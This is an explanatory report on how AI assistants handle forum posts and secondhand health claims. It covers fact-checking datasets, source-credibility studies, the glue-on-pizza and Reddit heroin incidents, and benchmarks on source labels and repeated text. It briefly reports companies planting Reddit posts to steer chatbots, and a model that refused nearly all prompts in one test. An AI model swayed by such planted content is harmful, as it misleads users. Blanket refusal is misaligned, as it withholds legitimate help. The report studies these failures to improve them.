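FEVER is a set of about 185,000 claims that James Thorne and colleagues released in 2018 for training and testing fact-checking systems. Annotators labeled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", using the third label when Wikipedia, their only source, didn't have enough evidence to decide. The claim that the cousin fell ill would get the third label whether or not it was true, since Wikipedia has no page about the cousin.

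AVeriTeC, a dataset from 2023, is closer to what an assistant does. It contains 4,568 real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated, and its annotators searched the web for answers to questions about each one. Its fourth verdict covers claims with conflicting evidence and cherry-picked claims, which are accurate but leave out important context. An assistant could easily cherry-pick from the supplement post. Even if a hospital confirmed the cousin's illness, an answer that mentioned the cousin but not how many people take the capsules would mislead.

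Failing to find evidence can lower a credence, but only if the search was more likely to find something if the claim is true. Failing to find the cousin's hospital record is uninformative, because hospitals keep such records private whether or not the claim is true. Failing to find an official warning can lower the credence. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that regulators would have issued one by now if the supplement harms livers, and a 0.01 probability if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of finding no warning is then 0.6 divided by 0.99, or about 0.6, which lowers a credence of 5% to about 3%.

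That is a modest change, but "there is no evidence that this supplement harms the liver" makes it sound much bigger. Many readers will take the sentence to mean that someone ran a study and found no harm. If nobody has run one, the assistant should say so.

### Grading outlets and passages

The simplest way to grade a source is to look up its publisher. Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run American website, rates thousands of outlets for factual accuracy and political bias. A rating is easy for software to use, but it doesn't include the reasons for the score. Schlichtkrull therefore proposed *media background checks*, short summaries of who owns and funds an outlet, what its biases are and which fact-checks it has failed.

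Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 of these checks from the website and tested whether language models could write their own. GPT-3.5 reproduced 22.7% of the facts in the human-written checks from memory, and 26.1% with Google searches. The scoring was somewhat harsh, since even a human-written check scored only 84.1% on average against itself.

Incomplete background checks still helped. Eleven researchers in fact-checking and related fields compared pairs of GPT-4 answers to questions about controversial subjects and known misinformation. GPT-4 used the same web page for both answers in a pair, but for one it also had a machine-written background check on the page's publisher. The researchers preferred the answer written with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the other answer in 26. They also rated answers written with the check less misleading (1.57 on a five-point scale, against 2.58).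 The test measured readers' opinions of the answers, not whether the answers were correct.

*MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) built on this work by storing 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets, so other researchers can repeat the test without paying for live searches. Eight models with access to the documents reproduced between 24.6% and 29.9% of the facts. GPT-3.5, by far the oldest, beat most of the others at 28.2%, though GPT-5 mini made the fewest errors. The study didn't include the strongest models available in 2026.

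Background checks suit newspapers better than forums. Reddit has millions of authors, so a grade for the whole site would be the same for a careful nurse and for someone selling capsules. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that, according to moderators of a biohacking forum, companies selling peptides and hormone treatments have been planting posts for chatbots to pick up. For the supplement post, an assistant would need to grade the account and the thread rather than the whole site.

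Other methods rate the credibility of each passage. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024), by Pan and colleagues, introduced *credibility-aware generation*, in which the developer trains the model to take into account a credibility label on each retrieved passage. Having people assign these labels is slow and expensive. *CrEst* (2025) instead estimates each passage's credibility from how closely the passages agree with one another. Nine copies of the supplement post would agree perfectly, so a system using this method should remove copies first.

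### What assistants cite on disputed claims

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025; presented at EACL in March 2026) is the most direct comparison of the sources that assistants choose for themselves. The researchers took 100 claims from fact-checking articles about health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They asked four assistants about each claim in six ways, three as a fact-checker and three as someone who believed it. They graded the cited websites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, and used another language model to judge whether the cited pages supported the assistants' answers.

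| Assistant | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Social media | Chats citing disinformation | Statements with support in cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 14% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 2.0% | 4.3% | 15% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 86% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 4% | 74% |

Poor sources made up a small share of citations but appeared in a larger share of conversations. Only 2% of GPT-5's sources had low credibility, but it cited about 20 sources per chat, so roughly one chat in seven included a disinformation site. Perplexity cited six per chat and had far fewer such cases. On health claims, all four assistants did better than their own averages, and Qwen Chat cited no low-credibility sources.

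GPT-4o's share of low-credibility sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7% when the user spoke as a believer, but the margins of error overlap. GPT-5 cited credible sources more often in the 10% of chats where it switched to a slower "thinking" mode (86%, against 70% otherwise). Vykopal and colleagues suggest that reasoning improved its choice of sources. The switch was automatic, however, so those chats may have been about claims with better coverage.

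The study is of little use for judging individual forum threads because Vykopal and colleagues gave all social media the same "mixed" grade, so a careful firsthand account counted the same as a hoax. The assistants in it are also from 2025, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

### Six ways to word the answer

Suppose the assistant has found only the supplement post. The table shows what a reader could reasonably conclude from each of six ways of reporting it.

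| Wording | What it implies |
|---|---|
| "This supplement causes liver failure." | Researchers have established the cause, and users should expect the harm. |
| "This supplement can cause liver failure." | The harm may be rare, but researchers have established the cause. |
| "Reports link this supplement to liver failure." | There are several cases, probably with doctors or regulators behind them. |
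| "Some users had liver failure after taking it." | Several people fell ill, and the assistant accepts that they did. |
| "One forum user reports liver failure after taking it." | The poster was the patient. |
| "One forum user reports, secondhand, that a friend's cousin lost liver function after taking it for two weeks." | There is one case, and the poster did not observe it. |

Only the last wording matches the post. The second is the easiest mistake to make, because an assistant that writes "can" sounds cautious but is still asserting that the supplement is to blame. The fifth looks like honest attribution, but it leaves out the friend and the cousin, so readers would take hearsay for a firsthand account. Even the last wording hints at a cause with "after", so the assistant should add that the story can't show whether the supplement was responsible.

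Another limit of accurate attribution is that a label such as "secondhand" may not stop a story from unduly influencing readers. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect a speaker to say only what is relevant, so a reader will assume that the assistant had a reason to mention the cousin. In a study by Jaramillo and colleagues, participants rated a treatment lower after reading about one patient whose result was already included in the trial's data. Sometimes the only way to avoid this effect is to leave the story out.

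Omission is right when good studies already answer the question, when the post looks like a joke or an advertisement, or when it accuses a named person and nothing else supports the accusation. The assistant should assert a claim only when independent evidence supports it, and then it should cite that evidence instead of the post. Attribution is for the cases in between, where the story could reasonably change what someone does and nobody has settled whether it is true. The supplement post is one of these, because liver failure is serious and watching for symptoms costs almost nothing. A full answer might read:

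> I found no official warning or published case of liver injury for this brand, but I also found no study that looked for it. One forum user says a friend's cousin lost liver function after taking it for two weeks, but this secondhand report can't show whether the supplement was responsible. Some herbal products do injure the liver, so dark urine or yellow eyes would be reasons to stop taking it and see a doctor straight away.

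If the user has already mentioned dark urine, the assistant should start with the last sentence and drop the "if". It can then leave out the forum story, which adds nothing to the advice.

### What a footnote adds

Assistants often attribute a claim only with a small citation number at the end of a sentence. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how such citations affect trust. In their study, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers attached zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links that the researchers had picked at random from other people's questions.

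Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, although relevant links raised trust further. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They looked at the links for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (just under 10%), and looking only meant holding the mouse over the number to see the web address. When they looked at random links, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. The extra trust therefore seems to come from people who don't look at the links.

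The effect may be less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. The comparison of zero, one and five citations treated about 3,000 ratings as separate observations, although each person gave ten. People also chose their own questions, and most trusted the answers with or without links.

Anthropic tells users to review the sources that its assistant Claude cites, because the original pages may contain context that the answer leaves out. This is good advice, but few people will follow it if they behave like these participants. Readers would trust a sentence such as "this supplement can cause liver failure [1]" more because of its footnote, but most would never learn that the footnote led to a forum. The sentence itself therefore needs to include the words "one forum user" and "secondhand".

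### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews suggested thickening pizza sauce with an eighth of a cup of glue. The advice apparently came from a decade-old joke on Reddit, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI Overview tells you to eat glue. (Don’t.)*. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post about this and similar mistakes, Google blamed "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". The answer seems to have reproduced its source accurately, but the source was not a sincere claim, so a system following the procedure should have rejected it at the first step.

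Google said it had limited satire in AI Overviews, as well as user-generated content in answers that could give misleading advice. But Fortune (2024), citing The Verge, reported that asking how much glue to add to pizza still produced the same result. This time the answer cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake.

Grading sources by outlet would have made this second error worse, because a business news site normally ranks above a joke on Reddit. The article existed only because of Google's first answer, so it did not independently support using glue. The system also had to distinguish mentioning a claim from endorsing it, which is why fact-checking pipelines include a step to determine whether evidence supports or opposes a claim. The question was also misleading, since "how much glue" assumes that some amount is right.

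### Heroin for pain

Reddit Answers failed in a different way in 2025. A healthcare worker who had posted in a forum for family doctors noticed that Reddit had added a link to an AI-generated answer about treating chronic pain. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* quotes the worker as saying that the first post the answer cited urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom, a herbal extract. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* noted that the FDA warns against kratom because it can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction.

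The worker then asked whether heroin had any medical use for pain. According to Futurism's *Reddit’s AI Suggests That People Suffering Chronic Pain Try Opioids*, the answer was that heroin and other strong narcotics are sometimes used for pain, under strict rules. It also included one user's claim that heroin had saved their life but led to addiction, and ended with a quote from that user praising the drug.

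By the standards of the wording table, the reply attributed the story well. It made clear that this was one person's firsthand account and that this person had become addicted. The headlines about Reddit's AI suggesting heroin overstated the quoted words. But the worker had asked about medical use, and one person's belief that heroin saved them can't answer that question. The system seems to have skipped the search for independent evidence. British doctors prescribe heroin for severe pain under its medical name, diamorphine, while American doctors cannot. A reply that said so would have answered the question without the story.

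In response, Reddit stopped showing these related answers on sensitive topics beneath posts. Moderators of health forums had also complained that they couldn't switch the feature off or flag a dangerous answer, and Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* found no sign that Reddit planned to give them these controls. Blocking whole topics prevents this kind of error, but it also hides useful accounts from people who have found safer ways to live with pain. Letting moderators remove individual bad answers would keep more of those accounts visible.

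### What developers' rules say

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each developer wants its models to behave, but they aren't proof that the models do. Under the constitution that Anthropic released in January 2026, Claude should be suitably sceptical of content from unreliable websites but can place more trust in well-established tools. It should also hold and express beliefs with no more or less confidence than the evidence supports. The constitution doesn't set a scale for grading forum posts.

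OpenAI describes the core of its Model Spec as a "Chain of Command", which determines which instructions take priority when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Text on a web page has no authority of its own under this scheme, and Anthropic's constitution has a similar rule. Such rules protect against a forum post that tells assistants to recommend a brand of capsules. They don't help a model decide whether to believe a false story about a cousin, because the story contains no instructions.

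OpenAI updated the Model Spec on August 18, 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. That guidance applies to the question about how much glue to use, and it would also apply if a user who had read the supplement post asked, "Since this stuff destroys your liver, what should I take instead?" A good answer would address the premise before suggesting an alternative.

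Google's guidance is the most specific about personal experience. The company pays people to rate search results, and in December 2022 it added "experience" to the qualities they look for, alongside expertise, authoritativeness and trust (Google, 2022). Search Engine Roundtable quotes the company's explanation that in some situations people most value content from someone with "first-hand, life experience". Google then expanded its guidance for rating forum pages (Google, 2023). The ratings help Google evaluate its ranking systems but don't directly change where a page appears.

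The supplement post wouldn't earn credit for experience, because the poster only heard about the illness. A post by the cousin might. But Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) treat health and money as topics on which bad information can do serious harm, where a firsthand account can rate highly if it is trustworthy, safe and consistent with expert consensus. That condition would exclude most dangerous advice, but it would also count against posts from the first patients to report a harm that experts don't yet recognise.

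### Reports that institutions miss

In early 2021, many people wrote online that their periods had become heavier or less regular after a COVID-19 vaccine. The main vaccine trials had not collected data on periods, so official sources had little information about this. In January 2022, Alison Edelman and colleagues reported that vaccination lengthened the cycle by less than a day on average, based on the cycle records of 3,959 people. That October, the European Medicines Agency's safety committee recommended listing heavy menstrual bleeding as a possible side effect of two of the vaccines.

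An assistant that answered "there is no evidence that the vaccines affect periods" in March 2021 would have repeated what many official sources implied and suggested to thousands of people that they were imagining changes to their periods. It could instead have said that many people were reporting changes, that the trials hadn't asked about periods, and that nobody yet knew whether the vaccines were responsible. That answer would have remained true as the evidence came in.

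Patients notice some harms first for ordinary reasons. Trials often use a fixed list of questions and end after a few months. A family doctor may see only one patient with a rare problem, while a forum brings together 50. Doctors sometimes don't believe patients' reports, as the women with pelvic mesh found. Also, only patients can observe their pain or exhaustion directly.

Forums were also full of false claims in 2021 that the vaccines caused infertility, and an assistant that passed on every patient's report would have helped to spread them. Separating the claims in a post avoids much of this problem. A person who writes "my period was two weeks late, so the vaccine has made me infertile" is well placed to notice a late period but not to diagnose infertility. The assistant can report the late period and check the infertility claim against studies of pregnancy rates.

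An assistant can also direct a story to someone who can investigate it. In the United States, people who think a supplement has made them ill can report it to the FDA themselves. If the poster persuaded the cousin to do that, investigators could contact the cousin and ask for the hospital records.

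## Testing how models treat source, repetition and shared origin

Most models do not overtrust the person who wrote a forum post in the prompt. In experiments, they gave less weight to social media users than to newspapers or government offices, and they accepted fewer false health claims from Reddit than from hospital notes. They handle repetition and track records less reliably. Many models gave one user's claim more weight when the same text appeared twice, and some barely used a source's track record even though they could identify which source had the better one.

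### False claims from Reddit and from hospital notes

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, ran the largest test on health claims and published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They gave 20 language models false medical claims in three settings: real hospital discharge notes, forum posts and invented cases. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each discharge note. Physicians also picked 140 examples of misinformation from more than 760 forum posts and checked the invented cases. The basic prompt asked the model to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated.

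ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that the models accepted false medical claims in 50,108 of about 158,000 basic prompts, or 31.7%. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives rates of 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives almost the same figures, 47% and 9%.

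The models' apparently healthy suspicion of forums may partly reflect differences between the claims used in each setting. One altered discharge note contained advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. One of the forum claims was about rectal garlic, which a model could reject regardless of who made it. Dennstädt writes that the notes contained "the same or similar" false information, but Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes separate sets of claims. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers would have to put the cold milk advice in a Reddit post and the garlic claim in a discharge note.

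Every claim in the test was also false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the claims because it refused to answer nearly all the prompts. The 9% figure therefore does not measure how often the same models would dismiss a true story from Reddit.

The models are also old, and current assistants would probably do better. GPT-4o did best, accepting 10.6% of the false claims overall, while some small models accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%.

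Omar and colleagues also added a bad argument to each claim. Adding that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance to about one in eight, while adding that a senior clinician endorsed it raised acceptance. The models seem to have treated a claim's stated popularity as a reason to doubt it, which makes their response to repeated text more surprising.

### The same fact from different sources

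Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, kept the claims fixed and changed only the name attached to them. They built 7,440 pairs of tables describing 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities. The two tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as the date of birth of a woman called Sarah Kim. No model could have learned the answer in training, and both versions were about equally plausible.

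The sources were fictional too. They were government offices, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, local newspapers, named individuals, and social media users with handles like @GrantedMortal7505, in the style that Reddit suggests to new users. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model had to choose answer A or answer B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each:

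source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If that rises to 70% when table A is labelled with the registry's name and table B with a username, the model's preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. The researchers ran every pair in both orders because many models favour whichever table comes first or last.

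Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. This order makes sense for dates of birth, which registries record. But Sarah Kim has no real date of birth, so nobody can work out how large the preference should be.

All 13 models also preferred a claim from any kind of source to one marked "No source available". In Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, government sources had an advantage of 29.6 points over a table with no source but only 3.4 points over a social media user. The user's handle was just two random words and four digits, which give a reader almost no information, so this model seems to have given it far too much weight. The wording was partly responsible, because a username or a personal name no longer helped consistently when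 the researchers left the other table unlabelled instead of marking it as having no source.

Models also preferred social media accounts with more followers and newspapers with higher circulation. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, so the models were responding to popularity and not just to a large number. A follower count should matter very little for the supplement post, because a popular poster is no closer to the cousin than an obscure one, and anyone can buy followers.

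The test conditions differ considerably from how people use an assistant. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models still gave it little probability (0.2% for OLMo 2 32B), though Qwen2.5 32B gave it about half. The tables also left out how a post is written, including the hesitations and spelling mistakes that can make a forum user seem more or less believable. All 13 models are now much less capable than the best ones.

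### Friends, experts and other models

A source label can also outweigh better evidence. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models 900 yes-or-no questions, 300 each on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. The prompt also included an answer attributed to one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models. This answer was wrong about half the time.

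| Question type | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends who gave wrong answers had about the same effect as nine models that did. The measured effect overstates their influence, because the tested models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong with no outside opinion. The friends probably added only a few percentage points to the error rate.

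Following nine unanimous experts is usually reasonable, and the models had no information showing that these experts were right only half the time. The reading questions are the clearest case of overtrust, because the prompt contained the relevant passage and the models still often gave the experts' wrong answer.

In another experiment, the four models received conflicting answers from one person and another language model. They rarely changed their original answers. When they did, they moved towards a human expert 81% to 95% of the time but towards a friend only 28% to 40% of the time, so they gave a friend less weight than the other language model.

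That might be fair for quiz questions, where a friend has no special knowledge. But if models treat observations the same way, that would be a mistake with the supplement post, because the cousin's friend may have seen the yellow eyes and no expert outside the hospital did. Bajaj and Tiganj tested only opinions, so their results don't show whether models distinguish opinions from observations.

A model usually can't check whether a source label is true. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give evidence even when nothing in the conversation confirms the claim. A poster can therefore make the story about the cousin more persuasive by adding "I'm a liver specialist", and a company faking posts would know to do the same.

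The same work found that models adopt an error from an outside source more often when it matches an answer they already found plausible. Models might therefore accept a false story about a herbal supplement causing liver damage more readily than one about it causing hearing loss, because liver damage fits what they have learned about such products.

People have similar weaknesses. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to judge the reasoning in online comments under different source labels. The labels biased people more than they biased the models.

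### Knowing a source's record without using it

A source's track record is a better guide than a job title. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models use track records. They wrote 500 short fictional scenarios about everyday facts, such as whether a reference binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. In one test, two observers disagree. One was right in seven of eight earlier verified cases, and the other in four of eight.

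The researchers asked each model, in separate requests, which observer had the better record and which answer the evidence supported. Then they swapped the two records and asked again. If both answers start out equally likely and the observers err as often as their records suggest, the odds favour the better observer's answer by 7 to 1:

(7/8 × 1/2) / (1/8 × 1/2) = 7

A model with only this evidence should therefore switch its answer every time the records are swapped. The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

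| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

The models identified the better record about equally well but differed as much as possible in using it. Asking an assistant which of two sources is more reliable is therefore a poor test of how it will treat them. Schuster and colleagues found a milder mismatch when they asked models directly which source was more credible. The answer contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

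Qwen3.8-27B may have given the records some weight even though its measured effect was zero. The test measured only which answer a model chose, so a model whose confidence in an answer fell from 95% to 60% would show no effect, while one that moved from 51% to 49% would show the full effect. For the same reason, GPT-6 Sol's 100 points show that it used the records but not that it gave them the right weight. Each scenario also included a trusted earlier record of the disputed fact, such as where the binder was that morning. A model could reasonably count that too, and Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer.

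Some of the models also interpreted the records less accurately than the table suggests. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, GPT-6 Sol identified the tie 99% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 4.3% of the time and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.3%.

Irrelevant features sometimes affected answers more than the record did. Swapping the records changed the answers of Qwen3.5-27B, an earlier model in the same family, by less than one point, while reordering the paragraphs changed them by almost 44 points, in favour of whatever came last. In a retrieval system, the search engine determines the order of the passages, so a model like this might accept or reject the supplement post because of its position in the prompt.

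The differences almost disappeared once a trusted check settled the question, and every model in the table chose the right answer at least 96% of the time. This supports checking the evidence before the source, especially since a forum account rarely has a record as clear as seven out of eight.

### One user, two tables

Schuster and colleagues also tested what happens when a social media claim appears twice and a conflicting government claim appears once. They compared three versions of this setup with the original test, where one user's claim and one government office's claim each appeared once.

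| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| One table naming two different users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables, each naming a different user | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, both naming the same user | 30.0 points |

When the social media claim appeared in two tables, all 13 models switched to it, even when both tables named the same user. When it appeared in one table that named two users, they stayed with the government's claim. Repeating the text caused almost all of the shift, and naming a different user in the second table added only about four points.

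This is close to the reverse of what the evidence justifies. A second copy could come from another witness only if a different user submitted it. There is some reason to give little weight to two users, because two people who submit identical tables may well have copied from each other, but there is no good reason for the 30 points from repeating one user.

When a table marked "No source available" appeared twice, models mostly preferred it to a table with a named source that appeared once. Telling the models that repetition shouldn't influence their choice weakened the effect but usually didn't remove it.

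Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people also find a statement more believable after hearing it again. In models, the effect could make retrieval risky, because a search about the supplement might return the original post, another thread that quotes it and a blog that copied it. The prompt would contain the cousin's story three times, and these 13 models would probably give it much more weight than a single post deserves.

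The models that Omar and colleagues tested became more suspicious of a claim when told that many people supported it. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that a model may be unpersuaded when told a claim is popular and still be influenced by seeing the claim repeated.

### Copies, relays and separate origins

Zhang and colleagues separated repetition from shared origin more carefully. The messengers in their scenarios are faithful relays. The researchers compared four versions of the evidence for one answer:

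- One messenger passes on one observer's record.
- The same messenger passes it on twice.
- Two messengers each pass on that record.
- Two messengers each pass on a different observer's record.

In the supplement example, the poster might post the story twice, two friends might each post what the cousin told them, or the cousin's sister might separately describe what she saw on the hospital chart. Only the sister's account adds a new observation. The table shows how much each step raised the share of choices that went to the reported answer, in percentage points. Since the messengers are faithful, the first two numbers in each row should be near zero and the last should be positive.

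| Model | Same messenger repeats | New messenger, same origin | New messenger, separate origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.3 | 14.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

Every model in the table responded more to a separate origin than to either kind of copy. GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal pattern, although it had almost ignored the observers' track records. Evidently, a model can be good at tracing reports to their origins without being good at using track records, so developers have to test both.

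Claude Opus 4.7 counted copies of a message as additional evidence. Repeating the message and then adding another messenger raised its support by 27.0 points in total, exactly as much as a real second observation did. GPT-6 Sol made the opposite mistake and chose the reported answer less often after the messenger repeated it. Repetition isn't evidence that a message is false, and the messengers in this test were faithful. On a real forum, though, an account that keeps posting the same story might be advertising, which would justify some suspicion.

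The response to a separate origin also depended on the rest of the scenario. In another part of the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues varied the observers' records, the quality of the evidence and whether the reports shared an origin, all at once. GPT-6 Sol's response to separate origins was then only 0.7 points. Its choices depended almost entirely on the observers' records, which may have kept anything else from changing them.

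Most of these models handled repetition much better than the 13 in Schuster and colleagues' test. This may be partly because they are newer, since three are later versions of Qwen, one of the model families in that test. The scenarios also stated which record each messenger was passing on, information that forum threads rarely include.

### When reports from one source still add something

Ignoring every report after the first from the same origin works for exact copies, but it is too strict when each person retelling the story can make separate mistakes. Suppose three friends each heard the cousin's story and wrote it down independently. Their accounts can't correct the cousin's mistakes, because all three depend on the cousin, but if they agree, it is less likely that one of the friends misheard.

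Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much such reports are worth. In their model, each report is right 65% of the time, and a number measures how far reports from one source share their errors, from 0 (they err independently) to 1 (they are always right or wrong together). The table shows the value of three agreeing reports from one source and the credence they would produce, starting from 50%.

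| Shared error | Worth in independent reports | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 65% |

The three friends' accounts deserve more weight than one report unless they repeat exactly the same errors, but less than three reports unless their errors are independent.

Shao and colleagues then gave four current models problems of this kind, with and without an instruction to count each source only once. When the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, which typically left their answers about 21 percentage points from the correct probability. Without the instruction, their answers were almost exactly right. But counting every report in full is correct when errors are independent, so this result doesn't show that the models can spot copies.

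Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, performed worse with the instruction when errors were independent and better when the reports were perfect copies. Without the instruction, it had probably been counting copies as extra evidence. No single rule about counting sources suits every model or every set of posts.

These prompts also stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly they depended on one another. For forum posts, an assistant has to estimate both, and sometimes the text makes that impossible. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that readers cannot always recover the true grouping of reports when different sets of origins could have produced the same visible text. Two short posts that say "my friend's liver failed on this stuff" might describe one friend or two, and the words alone don't show which. The assistant could look for dates,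 places or other posts by the same accounts, or say that the posts may describe the same case.

How posts should be grouped also depends on the claim. Two posts about the cousin describe only one patient, but if one of the posters also mentions becoming jaundiced on the same capsules, that poster is a second patient. An assistant that deleted the post as a duplicate would lose that case, and perhaps the only firsthand report in the thread.

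### Telling overtrust, undertrust and copying apart

The clearest cases of overtrust involve signs of authority. Models accepted false advice in formal hospital notes and followed experts who contradicted a passage in the prompt. A forum post benefits from this only if it includes such signs, for example a claimed medical degree or a quoted discharge letter. The best evidence that models overtrust forum users themselves is the advantage that a random username gave in Gemma 3 4B, a single small, old model.

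Undertrust is harder to find, because none of these experiments gave models a set of true forum stories and counted how many they dismissed. The low acceptance rate for Reddit claims could reflect either good judgement or a tendency to reject almost anything from Reddit. But GPT-6 Sol's reaction to a repeated message is a clear case of undertrust, and so are the losses from telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once. A model that ignores track records undertrusts careful observers and overtrusts careless ones.

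Favoring repeated claims is a separate problem from trusting forum users. All 13 models in Schuster and colleagues' test ranked social media below government, but switched to the social media user's claim when that user's table appeared twice. Making a model give Reddit less weight would therefore not solve the problem, and would make the model worse at handling a true firsthand account that appears only once.

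A developer whose assistant warns too strongly about the supplement can find the cause by changing the prompt one step at a time. If the warning weakens after the developer removes the copies of the story, the assistant was counting them as separate evidence. If it weakens only after the developer removes the poster's claim to be a liver specialist, the assistant was trusting that claim too much. To test whether the assistant trusts stories too little, the developer needs one that later proved true, and can check whether the assistant gives it any weight when it comes from an ordinary username.

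## Finding out what a model absorbs from forum text in training

To find out how a claim got into a model's weights, researchers usually train a model on invented statements and then question it, because changing the prompt can't show this. Inventing the statements lets them know exactly what the training text contained.

### What next-word prediction rewards

Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 100 posts contain the words "this supplement is", and 70 continue with "dangerous" and 30 with "safe". The model scores best on those posts by giving "dangerous" a probability of 70%. That is an accurate estimate of what people write, but it could be far too high as the probability that the supplement is dangerous, since 60 of the 70 posts might be copies of one story.

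To do better than copying frequencies, a model has to find something else in the data that favours the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training provides this. Small models learned from 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured how much probability went to the correct solution:

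share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total probability of all the possible wrong solutions)

A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models scored 59.0%, and the three smaller ones scored below 50%. When the errors all followed one false rule, no model preferred the correct solutions, and the largest scored 48.8%. The models slightly favoured the truth over one false rule of a different design, so making errors consistent doesn't always stop models from favouring the truth.

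These were tiny models doing mathematics, but if the pattern holds for forum text, training may partly filter out scattered mistakes while keeping myths that many posters share. A hundred posters who all repeat the same wrong dose would then do more damage than a hundred who each misremember the dose differently.

Krestnikov also found that testers can overestimate a model's preference for an answer if they compare it with only one alternative. Suppose half of the posts call a supplement safe and the other half blame it equally often for ten different illnesses. A model that copied these frequencies would give "safe" 50% and "causes liver damage" 5%. A tester who compared only those two answers would conclude that the model strongly favors "safe", although the ten illnesses together also get 50%. In Krestnikov's largest main model, comparisons with a single wrong answer exaggerated the preference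 for the truth three- to fourfold.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models were more likely to recall facts correctly if they appeared more often in the training text, and that this link grew stronger as training went on. Those facts were true, so the result concerns memory more than belief. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) comes closer to belief. Three models estimated how often people make a given type of statement, and their estimates predicted how they fact-checked misinformation worded with uncertainty. But nobody had counted how often such statements appeared in the training data.

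### How the source gets lost

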